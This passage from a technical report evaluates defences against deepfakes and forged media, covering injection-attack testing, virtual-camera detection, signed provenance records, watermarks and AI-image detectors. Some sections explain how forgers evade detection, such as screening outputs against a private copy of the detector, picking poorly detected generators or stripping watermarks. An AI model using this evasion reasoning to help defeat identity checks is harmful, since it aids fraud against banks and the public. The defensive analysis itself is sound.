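A check on the device is weak because the attacker may own the device and can alter what it reports. CEN concedes that an app can't be certain its data came from the trusted camera, and that defences against delivery methods therefore usually depend on cryptography. In device attestation, for example, a protected chip in the phone signs a statement about the software the phone is running, and the server checks the signature. This leaves a gap if the chip attests to the operating system but the camera doesn't sign its images. Camera makers could close the gap in the camera's firmware, but the experts quoted by Biometric Update don't expect this to become mandatory soon, since many webcams and built-in cameras have no such protection.

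A random challenge asks the user to perform a randomly chosen sequence of movements. If the server chooses among 100 equally likely sequences and the attacker has prepared a video of one, the video fits 1% of the time. Ten attempts give the attacker nearly a 10% chance, so the service also has to limit attempts. CEN suggests more than a hundred possible sequences because prepared forgeries are usually the best ones, since the attacker has had time to remove their flaws. The server should choose the sequence and encrypt it so that the attacker can't read or change it in advance.

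Face-swapping software can answer such challenges live, whether the video is injected or shown to a camera, but CEN notes that asking the user to pass an object in front of their face makes visible errors more likely. A system can also challenge the camera, for example by commanding a change of focus and checking that the picture blurs and sharpens at the right moments. An old recording won't show the change, and the user doesn't have to do anything. This works better in a mobile app than on a web page because apps can control the camera more closely.

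Content analysis is the method most like ordinary forgery detection, and its record is mixed. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested commercial liveness services with deepfakes in *Seeing is Living?* and found that most had no specific defence against them. Some of the services that had one could detect high-quality fakes but missed low-quality ones. The services have had four years to improve since then, but the result is a reason not to assume that a detector which catches the most convincing forgeries will also catch crude ones.

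Even perfect proof that a video came from the camera wouldn't show that a living person was in front of it. The attacker could go back to pointing the camera at a screen. That would bring back the moiré patterns and tablet edges that liveness detection can look for, so proof of origin makes liveness detection useful again.

### Detecting a false camera from its behaviour

Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual camera detection*, measured one of these defences at fixed thresholds. The researchers work for Verigram, which develops remote identity checks, so this is a vendor's test of its own method. Their detector tests how the camera responds to changes in settings and ignores the face. A web page requests a series of picture heights, from 11 to 10,001 pixels, and frame rates, from 1 to 200 per second, from the camera. It records what the browser reports, what the camera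 delivers and how long each change takes.

A physical camera usually needs time to reconfigure its hardware, while software can change its settings almost at once. In two sample sessions on Linux, the real camera took more than 50 times as long as the false one to apply each of four of the six requested heights. The times were similar for the other two heights, which is one reason the researchers trained a classifier on all the measurements instead of relying on a single rule.

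They used 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 attacks, and kept a fifth of each for testing. The classifiers' AUC was above 0.9, but the error rates at particular thresholds were much less encouraging:

| Attacks missed | Genuine users flagged |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 1% | 68.3% |
| 0.1% | 91.7% |

Even at the most lenient of these thresholds, the detector flags one honest user in seven. If 1 session in 100 were an attack, about 6% of its flags would be correct. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues nevertheless describe the false-alarm rate as low enough to screen users without much inconvenience. The other rows are imprecise because the test set had only about 560 attacks, so a miss rate of 0.1% amounts to less than one attack.

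The mix of devices may have made the task easier. Phones made up 90% of the genuine sessions but only 43% of the attacks. A rule that flagged every session from a computer would have caught 57% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 10% of the genuine sessions, without examining the camera. The classifier wasn't given the device type, but the supported resolutions and response times may well reveal it. An operator whose genuine users mostly use laptops could therefore see worse results.

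The researchers found that more training data noticeably improved the detector, and they propose using it at a lenient threshold, followed by liveness detection. This is sensible if a flag leads to a further check rather than a rejection. They limit their claims to false cameras, which attackers do not use when they overwrite the video elsewhere in the system. An attacker with enough expertise could also falsify the measurements.

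### What a CEN/TS 18099 certificate means

Laboratories that test liveness detection count how many attacks succeed. In tests under CEN/TS 18099, the laboratory instead looks for an attack that works. One success identifies a weakness, and repeating it at least once shows that an attacker could exploit it.

An international version, ISO/IEC 25456, is in preparation and builds on the European text. The working draft, ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), sets out three levels of testing:

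| Level | Kinds of forged material | Delivery methods | Laboratory effort | Attacks the system must stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None required | None required | 2–3 days, or self-assessment by the developer | Up to 19 points |
| Substantial | At least 10 | At least 2 | 25 days | Up to 39 points |
| High | At least 15 | At least 3 | At least 30 days | 40 points and above too |

The points measure how hard an attack is. The laboratory totals the points for the time, expertise, equipment, inside knowledge and access that the attacker needs, first to develop the attack and then to repeat it. Suppose an expert spends two weeks developing an attack with specialised equipment and can then repeat it within a day. If nothing else about the attack is difficult, it scores 24, and a system that it defeats fails at the Substantial level. If the only attack that succeeds scores 45, the system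 passes at that level, and the draft treats the weakness as a residual risk.

An attack's score can fall over time. If someone published a tool that let a beginner carry out the 24-point attack in under an hour on ordinary equipment, that attack could score 0. An iBeta employee quoted in Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), a sponsored article, presents this as an advantage because the method can keep up with technology. It also means that an old certificate may cover less than it appears to, because an attack that was once too difficult to count against the system may now be easy.

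Passing the draft's test doesn't show how often a system misses attacks, because the draft defines error rates only for honest users. It requires at least 300 genuine transactions and recommends that the system reject no more than 15% of them, which is three times the limit DHS used for false alarms in its liveness tests. Verigram's detector would barely meet that recommendation at its most lenient threshold, where it would miss one attack in ten.

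A system may also pass without having every defence tested. If the laboratory can't get any data into the system in the time allowed, the draft doesn't require the laboratory to make forged material. The system has then resisted the delivery methods the laboratory tried, but its ability to recognise a deepfake is untested. That would matter if an attacker later found another way in. Carta, who edited CEN/TS 18099 and directs a laboratory that offers such tests, writes that no system is invulnerable.

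Vendors have begun to advertise the tests they pass. *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation* (Burt, 2026) reports that Idemia's product stopped every attack. *ShareID secures high-level certification across PAD and IAD standards* (Liang, 2026) reports that ShareID also passed, and Persona (2026) announced certification at the High level for its Android software. Independent laboratories ran the tests, but the draft lets companies keep the laboratory's report private, so they may not announce failures. A certificate also covers only the product tested, so Persona's result for Android doesn't show how well its checks work in a web browser.

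Governments publish error rates that can be compared across many products, but their tests have mostly covered attacks other than injection. According to Biometric Update's *Remote Identity Validation Rally enters biometric PAD phase*, the first three phases of the DHS rally covered matching selfies to documents, checking the documents, and detecting presentation attacks. A product's low miss rate in the third phase is therefore weak evidence that it can detect injected video.

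Regulation is increasing demand for certificates anyway. Singal (2026), in *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS*, reports that European trust service providers, which supply services such as legally recognised electronic signatures, have until the end of 2026 to complete tests that include injection attacks. iBeta expects ISO to publish the international standard, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, in 2027, after that deadline. ISO's catalogue page listed it in mid-2026 as a working draft whose comment period had closed.

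### What NIST requires

In the United States, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), also known as SP 800-63-4, set rules for online identity checks. The volume on identity proofing, SP 800-63A-4, treats injection and forged media together. A provider of remote checks must:

- use technical controls that increase confidence that a genuine sensor produced the images, such as detecting false cameras or modified phones
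- examine all submitted media for signs of manipulation
- send data only through authenticated, protected channels.

NIST recommends, but does not require, device attestation and searching for traces of known AI generators. It requires random challenges, such as asking the user to move an object across their face, when a staff member conducts the check by video. Its rules on injection don't require these challenges in automated checks.

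For presentation attacks, the guidelines require the system to accept fewer than 7% of impersonation attempts, but they set no such limit for injected video. A provider must test its image-analysis software on available forgeries, record the miss rates and give them to client organisations that ask. A provider with a weak detector could meet this requirement by documenting the weakness, so clients have good reason to ask. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that the Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, released criteria for this volume in March 2026. Assessors can therefore check whether a provider has the controls, but it is harder to establish how well they work.

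### Signed records of capture and editing

An identity check can test the user and the phone during a live session. A newspaper that receives a photograph by email has no such session, so evidence of the photograph's origin has to be attached to the file or kept available elsewhere.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for attaching a signed record to a picture, video or sound file. When a camera that supports the standard takes a photograph, it computes a hash of the file's data, a short string of characters that in practice changes whenever the data changes. The camera puts the hash in a record with details such as the device and time, then signs the record with a private key. If someone crops the photograph in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a signed record that lists the edit and refers to the previous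 one. An AI image generator can also sign a record stating that it made the picture.

To check the file, the software verifies the signature with the matching public key, confirms that an organisation it trusts issued the certificate for that key, and recomputes the hash to see whether the picture has changed since signing.

A valid record proves that someone with access to the key signed those statements about that file, but not that the statements are true or that the scene was what it seemed. For example, a camera that signs its photographs can produce a valid record for a photograph of a screen showing a deepfake.

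A missing record proves very little, because most cameras and programs have never attached one and many files lose theirs. When a website resizes or recompresses a picture, the old hash no longer matches, so viewers get a broken record or none unless the website signs a new one. *SynthID-Image* (2025), a paper on Google DeepMind's watermark, notes that metadata is often stripped by accident and is trivial to remove deliberately. A signed record is therefore good evidence when someone wants to prove where a picture came from, but it is little help against someone who wants to hide the origin.

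### Watermarks placed by the generator

A watermark places evidence of an image's origin in the image itself. *SynthID-Image* describes a system in which an encoder program slightly changes an image after the generator has finished it, and a decoder program later checks for those changes. Because marking is a separate step, the system can work with any image generator, but it must be fast and must not visibly damage the image.

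A simplified example shows why detection can be so precise. Suppose the encoder hides a secret pattern of 100 bits, and the decoder reads 100 bits from each image. If an unmarked photograph gives random bits, about 50 will match by chance. The chance that 75 or more match is about 1 in 3.5 million, so with a threshold of 75, the decoder would raise about one false alarm per 3.5 million unmarked photographs. Ordinary forgery detectors can't approach that rate, because their false alarms depend on how much genuine photographs vary. Here the defender has chosen the pattern and only has to confirm that unmarked images give random bits.

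Processing the image damages the mark. If recompression flips each bit with a probability of 20%, about 80 of the 100 bits will still match on average, and the decoder will recognise about 91% of marked images. At 30% it will recognise only 16%, and at 50% the bits match only by chance. A watermark can survive several rounds of ordinary processing and then fail quite suddenly. Lowering the threshold would recover some of the images but cause more false alarms. *SynthID-Image* discusses letting the decoder abstain in doubtful cases, which is better than reporting that a damaged image has no mark.

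Watermarks and signed records can support each other. A watermark can carry an identifier that leads to a stored copy of the signed record, so a viewer can recover the picture's history after a website has removed its metadata.

The absence of a watermark is weak evidence that a picture is real. Suppose 200 of 1,000 pictures came from AI generators, 120 of those from generators that add watermarks, and the decoder can still read 90% of the marks. It identifies 108 generated pictures. Of the 892 that remain, 92 are also generated, so the absence of a mark lowers the probability that a picture is generated from 20% to about 10%. But this calculation assumes that people choose generators without thinking about watermarks. A forger will choose one that doesn't add them, so the absence of a mark doesn't help distinguish a forger's pictures from real ones.

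### Limits on how long a watermark can last

A watermark increases the total variation distance between generated and genuine images for someone who holds the key, but later processing can reduce that distance. If a program redraws images so thoroughly that marked and unmarked originals produce the same distribution of outputs, no decoder can tell from an output whether the original was marked.

More generally, no watermark can survive every change that keeps an image useful. A watermark with few false alarms must leave the great majority of possible images unmarked, including most of those as good as the marked one. If a determined forger can keep making random changes without lowering the quality, and those changes can eventually reach most of the equally good images, the result will probably be unmarked. This argument doesn't establish how much work removal takes, so a watermark may still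 stop casual users and catch people who never try to remove it.

Forgers may also want to add a watermark, since putting a generator's watermark on a genuine but embarrassing photograph can make it look fake. Making the watermark more robust doesn't prevent this and might help the forger, because a copied watermark would also survive processing. The operator also has to decide who may use the decoder. If it is public, anyone can check a suspicious picture, but forgers can test their attempts.

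*SynthID-Image* reports state-of-the-art results for one variant of its watermark, but the watermark's own developers ran the tests. Independent comparisons would be more useful to a buyer. NIST has organised a challenge to evaluate both the embedding and the detection of image watermarks, with the launch scheduled for October 2026 and the detailed evaluation plan to follow. The results will be informative about reliability only if they include detection rates at a fixed, very low false-alarm rate, both before and after processing.

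### Dependence on devices, generators and keys

Making a forgery more realistic doesn't help it defeat a digital signature, and images from a newer, more realistic generator can carry a watermark as easily as images from an older one. This gives signatures and watermarks a considerable advantage over detectors that look for flaws, which developers must keep updating as the flaws disappear. However, the defender needs control over devices or cooperation from the companies that make generators.

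A bank can require customers to use its own app and reject phones that fail an attestation check, although this will also turn away some honest customers with old or modified phones. A watermark depends on whoever builds or runs the generator, and the defender may have no influence over them. People who can download a generator and run it themselves can skip a watermarking step that happens after the image is finished. Developers can build the watermark into the model instead, but users may be able to remove it by retraining the model.

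Signatures also fail differently from detectors. A liveness detector that encounters a new kind of mask may miss some attacks and catch others, but a person who steals a camera's signing key can sign any number of forgeries, and all of them will pass. An attacker who takes over the camera's software may achieve the same result without obtaining the key, by getting the camera to sign injected data.

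Once the theft is known, the organisation that issued the certificate can revoke it. That stops new forgeries but also casts doubt on genuine pictures signed with the same key, unless an independent timestamp shows that a picture existed before the theft. Giving each camera its own key, rather than using one key for a whole model, limits the damage to one camera.

These checks work best where an organisation can refuse input that lacks proof of origin, as a bank can. A social network that refused every unsigned or unmarked picture would lose most of what its users post, so it still needs a detector that examines those pictures themselves.

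## Detecting AI-generated images from new generators

When an image has no signature or watermark, a newspaper or social network has to judge it from its pixels. Detectors that do this usually work well on images from the generators they were trained on. On images from new generators, their results range from near-perfect to worse than guessing, depending largely on what the detector learned in training and how the testers chose the images.

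### Traces that generators leave

Many image generators start from a small grid of numbers and enlarge it in steps, a process called upsampling. Others, including Stable Diffusion, remove noise from a compressed version of the image and then decode the result into pixels. These steps repeat the same arithmetic at regular intervals across the image and can leave a faint periodic pattern. People rarely notice it, but it appears as lines or spots in the image's Fourier spectrum, the same measurement of wave strengths that some morph detectors use.

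*Decoupling Semantics and Fingerprints* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the average spectra of real photographs with those of images from the early GAN ProGAN and from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The generated images had much the same overall spectrum as the photographs, plus a small distortion. ProGAN's upsampling produced vertical stripes, while Stable Diffusion's distortion consisted of isolated spots. On a logarithmic scale, the spectrum of images from generator A is roughly Φ + Δ_A, where Φ is the spectrum of real photographs and Δ_A is the generator's fingerprint.

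If two fingerprints occupy different frequencies, subtracting one spectrum from the other leaves both visible, so

|Δ_A − Δ_B| ≈ |Δ_A| + |Δ_B|.

Fingerprints at the same frequencies could partly cancel. For eight pairs of generators, the correlation between the two sides averaged 0.87 and ranged from 0.78 to 0.99. Correlation only shows that the two sides rise and fall together, so the fingerprints may still overlap somewhat. Even so, the result helps explain a common failure, in which a detector trained to detect ProGAN's stripes doesn't find them in an image from Stable Diffusion.

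A detector trained on images from one generator can fail on images from another. *SciFigDetect* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on scientific diagrams and charts made by two recent generators. A detector called Effort, trained on figures from Nano Banana Pro, was 97.6% accurate on that generator's figures but 28.4% accurate on figures from GPT-image-1.5.

Hu and colleagues also tried nine existing detectors without retraining them. None caught more than about 15% of the generated figures, and five caught less than 3%. The researchers had simplified the figures' colours to remove differences unrelated to generation, which may also have removed some of the traces the detectors needed. But the detectors had learned mostly from photographs and similar pictures, so it isn't surprising that they did poorly on charts.

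### Accidental differences between real and fake images

A neural network can learn to use any difference between the real and generated images in its training set, including ones unrelated to how the images were made. In GenImage, a widely used collection of about 2.7 million images, the photographs had been JPEG-compressed and most of the generated images had not, so a detector could score well just by recognising compression. *Where Detectors Fail* (Cao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) applies the usual correction, compressing the generated images at a JPEG quality of 96 before testing. This addresses the compression difference, but the real and generated images may also differ in subject, size or sharpness.

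These shortcuts are easy to miss because researchers often draw test images from the same collection as the training images. The accidental difference is then present in both sets, so the detector appears to work.

In *SSAFE*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) show that such a detector can reject most real images from a new source. They trained a simple classifier on the output of PE-Core, an existing image encoder. When trained on samples from OpenFake, a collection of 4 million images, the classifier accepted more than 99% of the real images in OpenFake's own test. But a version trained on 50,000 OpenFake images accepted only 29.7% of recent phone photographs and stock pictures. It still caught 94.9% of the generated images, so a test that counted only missed forgeries would not have revealed the problem.

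The same thing happened with another collection, AIGI-Holmes. The classifier was 99.9% accurate on that collection's test, which used ten recent generators, but it recognized only 42% of the real images in SocialRF, a social media collection, as real. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the training photographs, which came from older collections and had lower resolution than modern ones. The classifier had apparently learned to treat sharp, modern pictures as fake. Adding 5,000 recent photographs to the 45,000 training images raised its accuracy on SocialRF from 71% to 96%. Since no new generated images were added, the weakness must have been in the real half of the training set.

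### REALIS: a test with matched content

Gushchin and colleagues designed REALIS to remove as many of these shortcuts as possible. They started with 13 million images from the web and discarded 78%, including duplicates and watermarked or poor-quality images. One AI model described each remaining image, and another condensed the description into a prompt of about 35 to 50 words. Three or four generators then each made an image from that prompt. The generated images should show the same subject as the original, such as two dogs on a beach, so a detector can't succeed by learning which subjects are popular with people who use image generators.

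The researchers also applied the same limits on properties such as brightness and visual complexity to both halves. The finished dataset has 1.43 million images, and the generated ones come from 33 open and 9 proprietary models. Each photograph is in the same part of the dataset as all its generated counterparts, so no test image is a near-copy of a training image.

The hardest part, called Expert, has 130,000 images. To choose them, the researchers summarised every picture in 12 numbers describing its content and quality, and kept pictures from regions where real and generated images were about equally common. This reduced the average AUC of existing detectors only from 0.826 to 0.809, probably because matching the prompts had already removed much of the difference in content. Keeping only images from the strongest generators then reduced it to 0.723, and adding a strict quality requirement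 reduced it to 0.716. Most of the extra difficulty comes from the choice of generators.

REALIS also includes processed versions of the test images. The 35 kinds of processing range from blur, noise and compression to invisible watermarks and a few adversarial attacks, and each has five strengths. A program applied one to five of them to each image in random order, and often shrank the image afterwards. In the released images, 48% of these changes were at one of the two highest strengths. The program chose each strength independently, so about four in five processed images should have at least one change that strong. Many images on the web have probably been processed less heavily.

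The table gives AUC for three specialised detectors, as their developers published them and after retraining on REALIS. The Expert columns cover only the open generators.

| Detector | GenImage | Expert, clean | Expert, processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RINE, as published | 0.973 | 0.547 | 0.443 |
| RINE, retrained | 0.882 | 0.851 | 0.634 |
| SPAI, as published | 0.854 | 0.737 | 0.541 |
| SPAI, retrained | 0.847 | 0.827 | 0.594 |
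| UFD, as published | 0.801 | 0.440 | 0.422 |
| UFD, retrained | 0.712 | 0.823 | 0.752 |

RINE's AUC fell from 0.973 on GenImage to 0.443 on processed Expert images, so when comparing a real image with a generated one, it rated the real image as more suspicious slightly more than half the time. Its AUC was already only 0.547 on clean Expert images, so processing caused little of the drop. Retraining raised the AUC on clean images to 0.851, which suggests the design could detect images like these when trained on suitable examples.

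On the processed images, the best published detector scored 0.550 and the best retrained one, UFD, scored 0.752. The retraining covered only common changes such as JPEG compression, blur, noise, cropping and colour shifts. The test also included AI-based compression, repeated recompression and other changes that the retraining had left out.

### When a new generator is hard to detect

With enough variety in their training data, detectors can perform about as well on unfamiliar generators as on familiar ones. Gushchin and colleagues retrained the detectors on images from 19 generators. In the validation set, the average AUC was 0.864 for familiar generators and 0.870 for unfamiliar ones. In the main test set, it was 0.865 for familiar generators and 0.853 for unfamiliar ones. Some of the unfamiliar generators were closely related to models in the training set, which probably helped, but the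 results still contrast sharply with those of Effort, which was trained on figures from a single generator.

The same detectors did worse on the Expert images, with an average AUC of about 0.75. AUC varied by generator, from 0.86 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large-Turbo to 0.64 for Kandinsky 5. Images from proprietary models were barely harder to detect on average than those from open models. Among the proprietary models, AUC was 0.83 for Imagen 4 Ultra and 0.66 for Recraft V4.

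Operators can't infer a detector's miss rate on a new generator from the generator's design or the quality of its images, so they have to measure it on samples. Kandinsky 5 and Z-Image-Turbo use the same decoder as the FLUX models, but their images were harder to detect than FLUX.1-dev's, so detection must depend on more than the traces a decoder leaves. The best-looking images aren't always the hardest to detect, either. Software that predicts human preferences ranked HiDream-I1 highest of the open generators, yet its images were comparatively easy to detect.

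### What an AUC of 0.92 is worth

The DMID detector caught only 35% of one generator's images at its default threshold, despite an AUC of about 0.92. That threshold was strict, flagging less than 1% of real images, but many operators would want one at least as strict.

A low catch rate is unsurprising for a detector with an AUC of 0.92. If the scores of real and generated images follow bell curves of equal width, such a detector catches about 37% of generated images at a 1% false-alarm rate. AUC is higher because it averages the catch rate over all false-alarm rates, including rates of 20% or 50%, at which hardly anyone would run a detector. By the same estimate, the best retrained detector, with an AUC of 0.752 on processed images, would catch about 9% of generated images that have been processed, and the best published detector, with an AUC of 0.550, would catch less than 2%.

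False-alarm rates at default thresholds also vary widely between detectors. On the Expert images, the retrained detectors on average caught 45% of generated images and wrongly flagged 16% of real ones, but the false-alarm rate was below 0.05% for LASTED and 59% for Effort. Processing increased both kinds of error in most specialised detectors, so an operator who chooses a threshold on clean images can't expect the same error rates on processed ones.

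Researchers sometimes use a measure called F1 to summarise performance at a threshold. When real and generated images have equal weight,

F1 = 2d / (1 + d + f),

where d is the share of generated images caught and f is the false-alarm rate. A detector that flagged every image would score 0.67. The highest score on the Expert images was UFD's 0.70, and Effort came second with 0.68 despite wrongly flagging 59% of real images. DMID scored only 0.63. With its very low false-alarm rate, that score implies that it caught nearly half the generated images, which would make it far more useful than Effort to most operators.

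### Much better results in a competition

The best detectors did far better in the NTIRE 2026 competition, which was run by many of the researchers behind REALIS and had 511 registered participants and 20 valid final entries. The winning team, MICV from Ant Group, averaged an AUC of 0.997 on clean images and 0.972 on processed ones (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026, *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*). By the bell-curve estimate, those figures correspond to catching about 95% of clean generated images and 65% of processed ones at a 1% false-alarm rate.

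The competition used 42 generators and 36 kinds of processing. The organisers kept proprietary generators and most of the best open ones out of the official training set so that they would be new to entrants in the test. But entrants could collect their own training data. The winner, MICV, trained on millions of images, including some from Nano Banana Pro, GPT-Image, Seedream and Qwen-Image. The test included models from several of these families, so it was partly familiar to MICV.

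A team called Shallow Real achieved an AUC of 0.995 on clean images without extra data from the newest generators, using only the official training set and an older public collection. Its AUC on processed images was 0.834, which put it in ninth place. The best entries therefore stood out by handling processed images better. The top two teams trained very large networks on heavily degraded pictures. Another team added three kinds of damage to its training after inspecting the competition's validation images. A detector's operator doesn't have that advantage when a forger chooses the processing.

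These results don't contradict REALIS. Both tests took their photographs from the same three web collections, but the Expert images in REALIS are deliberately harder. Retrained UFD's AUC fell from 0.863 on the ordinary processed test images in REALIS to 0.752 on the Expert ones. The winners of the competition probably also had better detectors, since REALIS mostly tested older published designs. REALIS didn't test any of the competition's entries, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from easier images and how much from better detectors.

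### Training on thousands of generators

Developers can't collect images from future generators, but they can at least train on a wide variety of existing ones. Park and Owens (2024), in *Community Forensics*, gathered 2.7 million images from 4,803 generators. Most of the generators were Stable Diffusion variants that hobbyists and researchers had shared online, which Park and Owens downloaded and ran automatically. They tested a detector trained on these images on 21 generators absent from its training data, including commercial ones such as Midjourney and DALL·E 3.

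To separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, Park and Owens kept the number of training images at 100,000 and varied the number of generators from 3 to 3,333. Detection improved steadily and began to level off after about 1,000 generators. It improved even on images from GANs, although all the training generators used latent diffusion, the method behind Stable Diffusion, which generates images in a compressed form. Each added generator apparently brings some variation in content or processing that makes the detector less dependent on any one fingerprint.

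Training a detector on different kinds of generator can help as much as training it on a large number of them. A detector trained on 19 hand-picked generators, including GANs and several types of diffusion model, used less than half as many images as one trained on 4,763 downloaded generators, and did about as well on commercial models. Training on both sets worked best.

Across the 21 unseen generators, the best detector had a mean average precision of 0.987. Like AUC, this measures how well the detector ranks images, regardless of threshold. Its accuracy at the default threshold was only 89.2%. Park and Owens found that training on more generators improved accuracy more than average precision, which suggests that variety also makes the default threshold more suitable. They still consider the error rates too high for many critical uses and don't intend detectors trained on the dataset to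 be deployed directly.

The test is also getting old, as its newest generators date from 2024. The main evaluation didn't include long chains of processing like those in REALIS.

### A small, carefully chosen training set

Lee and colleagues, by contrast, trained their final detector on only 10,000 images. They used the PE-Core encoder to measure how similar different generators' images were, grouped the similar ones, and took eight representatives from 28 combinations of generator and subject matter. They paired these with photographs from old and recent sources.

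In its developers' own test of recent images, the detector accepted 98.3% of real photographs and caught 94.4% of generated ones. These rates are more useful than a high AUC because they were measured at a fixed threshold. But on a site where 1 image in 100 is generated, only about 36% of the detector's flags would be correct, and the rest would be false accusations.

The detector also did worse than its average on some generators. It caught every image from SDXL-Turbo, an older model, but only 78% of those from Seedream 3 and 72% of those from Ideogram. An adversary who knew this could use Ideogram to evade detection more often.

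Choosing the generators carefully accounts for only a small part of the success. When the researchers chose eight generators at random, overall accuracy on the same test fell from 96.4% to 94.9%. The choice of encoder made a much bigger difference. In a separate comparison on another collection, PE-Core reached 95.4% accuracy and the DINOv2 encoder reached 72.8%. Leaving the encoder unchanged during training isn't always best, because Park and Owens got consistently worse results that way with the encoders they tried.

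The test conditions were favourable as well. Lee and colleagues left out web photographs that were small, heavily compressed or watermarked, and they used photographs from the stock site Pexels for both training and testing, though not the same ones. Social networks receive many pictures of the kind they left out. Their 98.3% therefore doesn't conflict with the poor results on processed images in REALIS.

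On AIGIBench, an older collection with more varied forgeries, the detector accepted 98.6% of real images but caught only 80.1% of fakes. On images from four face-swapping programs, its accuracy was between 52% and 57%, hardly better than guessing. Lee and colleagues designed their detector for wholly generated images, and a face swap leaves most of the photograph untouched. Many harmful fakes are real photographs with one important part changed, so an operator can't rely on such a detector alone.

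### Asking a general-purpose model

Operators could also show a picture to a vision-language model and ask whether it is real. Gushchin and colleagues tried this with 18 open models that had no special training for the task. On the Expert images, their median AUC was 0.625 for clean images and 0.538 for processed ones.

| Model | Clean | Processed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 0.734 | 0.562 |
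| Gemma 4 31B | 0.705 | 0.622 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.706 | 0.555 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, with extended reasoning | 0.613 | 0.522 |
| InternVL3.5 4B | 0.492 | 0.464 |

Gemma scored 0.622 on processed images, better than the 0.550 of the best published specialised detector, but both scores are too low for practical use. Larger models generally did better within each family. Extended reasoning worsened results in both models tested with and without it, perhaps because longer reasoning can't recover fine detail that the model failed to perceive.

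Processing also made the vision-language models label more images as fake, both real and generated. They missed fewer generated images as a result, which could look like an improvement if false alarms weren't also counted.

The strongest general-purpose models are proprietary, and REALIS didn't test any of them as detectors, so its results can't show whether they would do much better. The wording of the prompt may matter too, as it did when GPT-4o judged morphed passport photographs.

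## What happens when forgers and detectors respond to each other

The generators in tests such as REALIS were new to many of the detectors, but nobody had designed them to get past a detector. A forger who adapts to a particular detector is a harder problem. Suppose a detector misses 10% of the images from a new generator. A forger with a private copy of the detector can check each image first and submit only those that pass. The miss rate on submitted images then rises from 10% to 100%, although neither the generator nor the detector has changed.

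A yearly contest on AI-written text shows how much tuning can matter. *Overview of PAN 2026* (Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026) describes the Voight-Kampff task, in which some entrants submit detection software and others submit AI-written texts meant to fool it. According to *UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff* (2026), only one of four text entries in 2024 did better than unmodified output from GPT-3.5. The best result in 2025 was about 13 times higher, although entrants had the same generators available. The paper attributes the increase to how entrants used the generators and edited the output. The organisers also changed the format that year, which may explain part of the increase.

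Detector developers adapted too. The winning detector in 2025, trained on deliberately altered text, scored 0.989 out of 1. A much simpler baseline that counts short sequences in the text scored 0.922.

### The order of moves

A developer trains a detector on known forgeries. A forger sees which forgeries get through and changes the next one accordingly. The developer eventually collects examples of the new forgeries and retrains the detector, so whichever side acts last can respond to what the other has already done.

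In an online identity check, the forger usually moves last, because the detector is already running when the forger prepares the video and the bank decides within seconds. The order can reverse if the forgery stays on file. A passport office can run next year's detector on this year's photographs, and an applicant can't improve a morph that the office has stored. If the detector catches the morph, the office can cancel the passport, though it can't undo any border crossings.

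The forger's progress also depends on what the detector reveals. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who know everything about a model, those who see its scores and those who see only its final output. A forger can use scores to tell whether a failed attempt came closer than the previous one, which a bare rejection doesn't show. An operator can slow forgers down by keeping scores private, but this is little help if forgers can get the same software elsewhere.

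The operator usually learns more slowly than the forger. A forger knows at once whether the bank opened the account, but the bank may not discover the fraud for months, because a missed forgery raises no alarm. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists delayed feedback as one barrier to adaptive defences. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), which studies protection for AI agents, points out that a defence typically stays the same after deployment and retains nothing from the attacks it blocked or missed.

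Suppose forgers submit 100 videos a day and find a method that raises the miss rate from 5% to 60%. Until the bank updates the detector, 55 more forgeries get through each day, or 1,650 in a month. If the bank needs 29 days to notice the fraud and one to retrain the detector, faster fraud reports would help much more than faster training. A hurried update may also raise the false-alarm rate or make the detector miss older kinds of forgery it used to catch.

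### Repeated attempts and the cost of failure

An early proposal for laboratory tests from the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for logging in, would have required fewer than 5% of attacks of each type to succeed. A 5% miss rate sounds low, but it applies to a single attempt. If m is the miss rate and the forger makes n independent attempts, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ.

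If a detector misses 5% of forgeries, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The chance could be higher for a product that only just passed testing. FIDO proposed at least 100 attempts per attack type, and a system that let through 4 of 100 could have a true miss rate of about 9%. The chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would then be 85%.

Locking an account after three failures reduces the forger's chance of getting in from 64% to 14%. This protects the individual customer better than it protects the bank, because a forger who makes three attempts on each of 100 accounts can still expect to get into about 14 of them, unless the bank recognises that the attempts are connected.

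Attempts with the same mask or video are rarely independent. In the extreme case, 5% of forgeries always pass and the rest never do. Twenty attempts with one forgery then have the same 5% chance of success as a single attempt. Using twenty different forgeries would raise the chance towards 64%, and a forger who finds one that works can use it every time. Correlation between attempts makes a first success less likely, but once one attempt succeeds, later ones are much more likely to succeed too.

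The price of a failed attempt can matter as much as the miss rate. If each attempt costs c and each failure costs a further L, the average cost of one success is

(c + (1 − m)L) / m.

If a detector misses 5% of forgeries and each attempt costs $10, a forger spends an average of $200 per success when failure has no consequences. If each failure costs the forger another $5,000 on average, through arrests or lost accomplices, that figure rises to $95,200. The same detector can therefore be a weak defence for a website and a strong one at a border, where officers can detain a traveller. But when most flags are false, officers can't treat every flag as proof of a crime, so they have to confirm the forgery by other means before making an arrest.

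### NIST's contest between generators and detectors

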